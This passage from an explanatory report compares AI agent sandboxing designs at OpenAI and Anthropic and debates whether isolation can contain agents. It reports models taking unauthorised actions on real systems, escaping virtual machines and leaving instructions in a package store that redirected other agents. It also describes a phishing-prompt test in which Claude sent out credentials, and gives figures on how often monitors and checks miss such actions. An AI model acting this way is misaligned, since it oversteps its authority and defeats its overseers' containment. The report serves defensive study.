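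This closes a route to somebody else's account, but the model can still pass what it reads to a connector. In Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic inspects some tool results by routing tool calls through proxies, which can check for planted instructions before the results enter the context. It prefers to check while the agent is working because a log made afterwards would show only a successful, authorised request.

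### How the designs compare

The table shows these designs and Codex as its documentation describes it. In the OpenAI research rows, "not described" means not described in the parts of the August incident report that cover the environment and the planned changes. In the Anthropic rows, it means not described in the company's article on containment.

| Design | What it isolates | Shared services still within reach | Connection to the model, and renderers | Who checks the output |
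|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research, before July 2026 | Code, in a container for each run | Package store and web cache, depending on the job | Browser in the container; connection not described | Monitors on many training runs, but not on the July evaluations |
| OpenAI research, by October 2026 | Code, in a container within a small virtual machine, with separate network controls | Stored copy of the web; services for performance figures, logs and authentication | Isolation required for vulnerable software that processes model output; connection not described | Automated monitors, with staff on call |
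| claude.ai | Code, in a temporary container | Connectors | Answers displayed in the user's browser, outside the container; connection not described | The user |
| Claude Code | Commands' ability to write files and use the network | MCP servers, and anything the user permits | Model outside the sandbox; renderers not described | The user, or an automatic check before risky actions |
| Claude Cowork | Code, in a virtual machine that sees chosen folders | Anthropic's API, connectors and local MCP servers | Harness outside; proxy checks requests to the API; renderers not described | The user; administrators can retrieve logs later |
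| Codex on a laptop | Commands' access to files and the network | Web search index and MCP servers | Model ordinarily on OpenAI's servers, outside the sandbox | The user, or a second model that reviews some tool calls |

The companies say where the model or its harness runs for three of the designs, and in all three it runs outside the boundary that contains the code. That boundary therefore doesn't restrict what the model passes from one tool to another. The controls in the table act on connections, files and suspicious behaviour. Unlike FIDES and CaMeL, none of them labels the data in the context and tracks the labels.

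OpenAI's October design deals with the problem mainly by leaving few places where the model can carry information. This works for training, where the company can choose the tasks and supply the web pages. Cowork's users want the agent to work with their own files and services, so Anthropic has to control many more legitimate exchanges.

The table also depends on what the companies have chosen to publish. In *The AI escape is a red herring*, Whiteley (2026) argues that the real problem is that people can't tell a good sandbox from a bad one.

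### When somebody else runs the test

A laboratory also can't always tell whether an environment is cut off from the internet, especially when another organisation built it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude models gained access to real computer systems during security evaluations because an outside environment was misconfigured. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but Claude was online. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four known cases came from evaluations built by the same partner. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

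Anthropic found the cases by reviewing its transcripts, but only after the models had acted on other people's systems. A test that tried to contact an outside address before each run would have revealed the error without any need to understand the model. On 9 October, Anthropic cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations.

In a test it reported on 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where the model took a series of unauthorised actions. A sandbox that only controls which addresses an agent can reach doesn't enforce limits on what the agent is authorised to do there.

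The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, draws the same distinction with the example of an agent that handles gym reservations. Its developer had controlled which booking service the agent could call but not whose reservations it could change. CoSAI recommends tying each action to a person, a resource and a set of conditions, and ensuring that any authority an agent passes on is less than its own.

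### Files that outlast the sandbox

A coding agent mainly produces files, which other programs then use. In July, the security company Pillar Security published research on agents that stayed in their sandboxes but still caused commands to run outside them. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) summarises the pattern as the agent writing a file within the workspace and a trusted program outside later acting on it. The program was a confused deputy, and the workspace was a storage channel in Lampson's sense. A project folder that the developer's other tools can't read would close this route, but then the developer couldn't use the agent's work in the usual way.

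Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of a related weakness in Claude Code, in which the file came from an outsider rather than the agent. A developer might download a project to review it, and Claude Code would read the project's settings, including commands to run, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed the reported flaws by making Claude Code wait for the answer before it reads or runs anything from the project. It advises other developers to treat opening a project with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

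The same fix is harder to apply to files that an agent writes for itself. Agents increasingly keep notes, memories and working folders between sessions. Anthropic warns that an instruction planted in any of these would re-enter the context each time the agent starts. A container that is deleted after every session, like the one in claude.ai, avoids this for its own files. Long-running agents need to keep their memory, so Anthropic expects developers to rely more on classifiers that check it when a session starts.

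### The dispute over whether sandboxing can be enough

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, took up the question in September in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026). He says there that he is mostly refereeing between other people's arguments.

People who think better sandboxes would solve the problem can point out that many of the failures were ordinary. OpenAI's agents shared a login. Green notes that when the company rebuilt the package store in July, it did not patch a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. The September escape began with a badly configured name server, and Anthropic's incidents with a configuration error. These failures do not show that a carefully built sandbox must fail.

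The best argument on this side probably comes from a test at Anthropic. In February 2026, one of its researchers tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included instructions to read a file of credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Claude's safeguards look for actions that depart from what the user wants, and here the user had entered the request. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped Claude, by blocking the outside address or keeping the credentials out of reach, either of which would have worked whatever the model decided.

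The opposing case begins with the fact that models have become good at breaking sandboxes. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits who tested whether GPT-5.6-Cyber could escape a virtual machine. The researcher said it succeeded often enough to have "removed all doubt" that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough for such a model. Even an innocuous feature like a display gave the model more to attack. OpenAI's agents also escaped from the company's small virtual machines in October.

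Anthropic's experience seems to conflict with this. It found virtual machines and gVisor dependable, and said the part that failed was the proxy it had written itself. But its account covers products in ordinary use, and it had judged its strongest model at the time, Claude Mythos Preview, too risky to release in April. Trail of Bits and OpenAI set out to break the sandbox with models that are especially good at breaking sandboxes. Their results are better evidence of what a determined agent could do, while Anthropic's experience is better evidence of where developers are likely to make mistakes.

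Supporters of sandboxing can reply that tests like these make sandboxes stronger. OpenAI sent fixes to the developers of gVisor, the Linux kernel and other widely used software. According to Constantin, OpenAI says its agents found no easy way out of the sandbox that its monitors would miss. But that reply depends on the monitors as well as the sandboxes, and OpenAI expects future models to find flaws it doesn't yet know about.

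Green raises a problem that would remain even if no agent ever escaped its sandbox. In a passage that Willison quotes, he points out that OpenAI's agents, each in its own sandbox, left instructions for one another in the package store, and that the instructions changed what the recipients did. Replacing the package store with email, Slack or shared documents, and the training runs with people's personal assistants, gives the ingredients of a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to the next. Those ingredients are a message that takes over an agent and an agent that passes the message on. Green adds that OpenAI's alignment researchers have found that models will spread instructions of this kind, although nobody has seen such an attack in the wild.

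Anthropic encountered a small instance of this problem after its phishing test. Staff discussed the malicious prompt in the company's Slack, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The company added a canary string to the conversation to detect if an agent picked up the prompt.

This objection is stronger than the one about escapes, because a better virtual machine would not address it. Instructions could travel through approved messages even if every sandbox worked exactly as designed. Removing the shared service is a good solution for a training run, but a personal assistant that can't read its owner's messages or send any would be of little use.

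Developers also can't rely on the model to stop what the sandbox misses. In a test of planted instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 followed them in about 0.1% of single attempts, but 5% or 6% of attackers succeeded when they could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went. An automatic check in Claude Code catches about 83% of the actions in which the agent goes further than it should. OpenAI is training its models to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents and to stop when a task is impossible. This should make failures less frequent, but Anthropic says that defences in the model will never be completely effective and so can't be the only protection.

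Much of the disagreement comes from treating all agents alike. Sandboxing can probably be nearly sufficient for a research run whose only approved output is a score, if the operator removes shared services and keeps the hardware separate. For an assistant that has to read strangers' messages and write to other people, sandboxing limits the damage from code, but the main risk is what the assistant is permitted to send. Reducing that risk requires limiting the assistant's authority or the flow of information.

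### What stronger isolation costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches, though this varies widely between jobs. In August, it had also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release, kept its largest planned run on hold and left a significant number of other jobs waiting to move to the new environment. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic also paused some training and reassigned teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their usual work.

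These drawbacks mostly involve time and money, but isolation can also make training less useful. Pearl points out that models trained and tested offline work in conditions very unlike those in which people will use them. A stored web page may be enough for practising research, but it can't accept an order or update when an item sells out. Developers can build working copies of sites instead. APPSO gives the example of WebArena, a research project with a shopping site, a forum and other services that anyone can run on their own machines. It checks the result of each task, for instance by looking for the code repository that the agent was supposed to create. Somebody has to build and maintain every such site, so the collection will always be much smaller and tidier than the web.

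Offline training may also make agents less safe, because an agent that has met only imitation websites could learn that nothing it does to a website matters. In Anthropic's incidents, models that had been told they were in a simulation attacked real systems when the isolation failed. Those cases do not show that offline training causes such behaviour, since the false claim about a simulation came from the models' instructions, but they suggest that developers should train agents to respect limits even in a simulation. OpenAI has not said whether its agents believe that their offline web is real.

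Cowork runs its agent in a virtual machine, which keeps it from reading the rest of the computer, but this isolation can interfere with customers' other security measures. Companies often install software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack, and that software can't detect what the agent does inside the virtual machine. Administrators can collect Cowork's logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.
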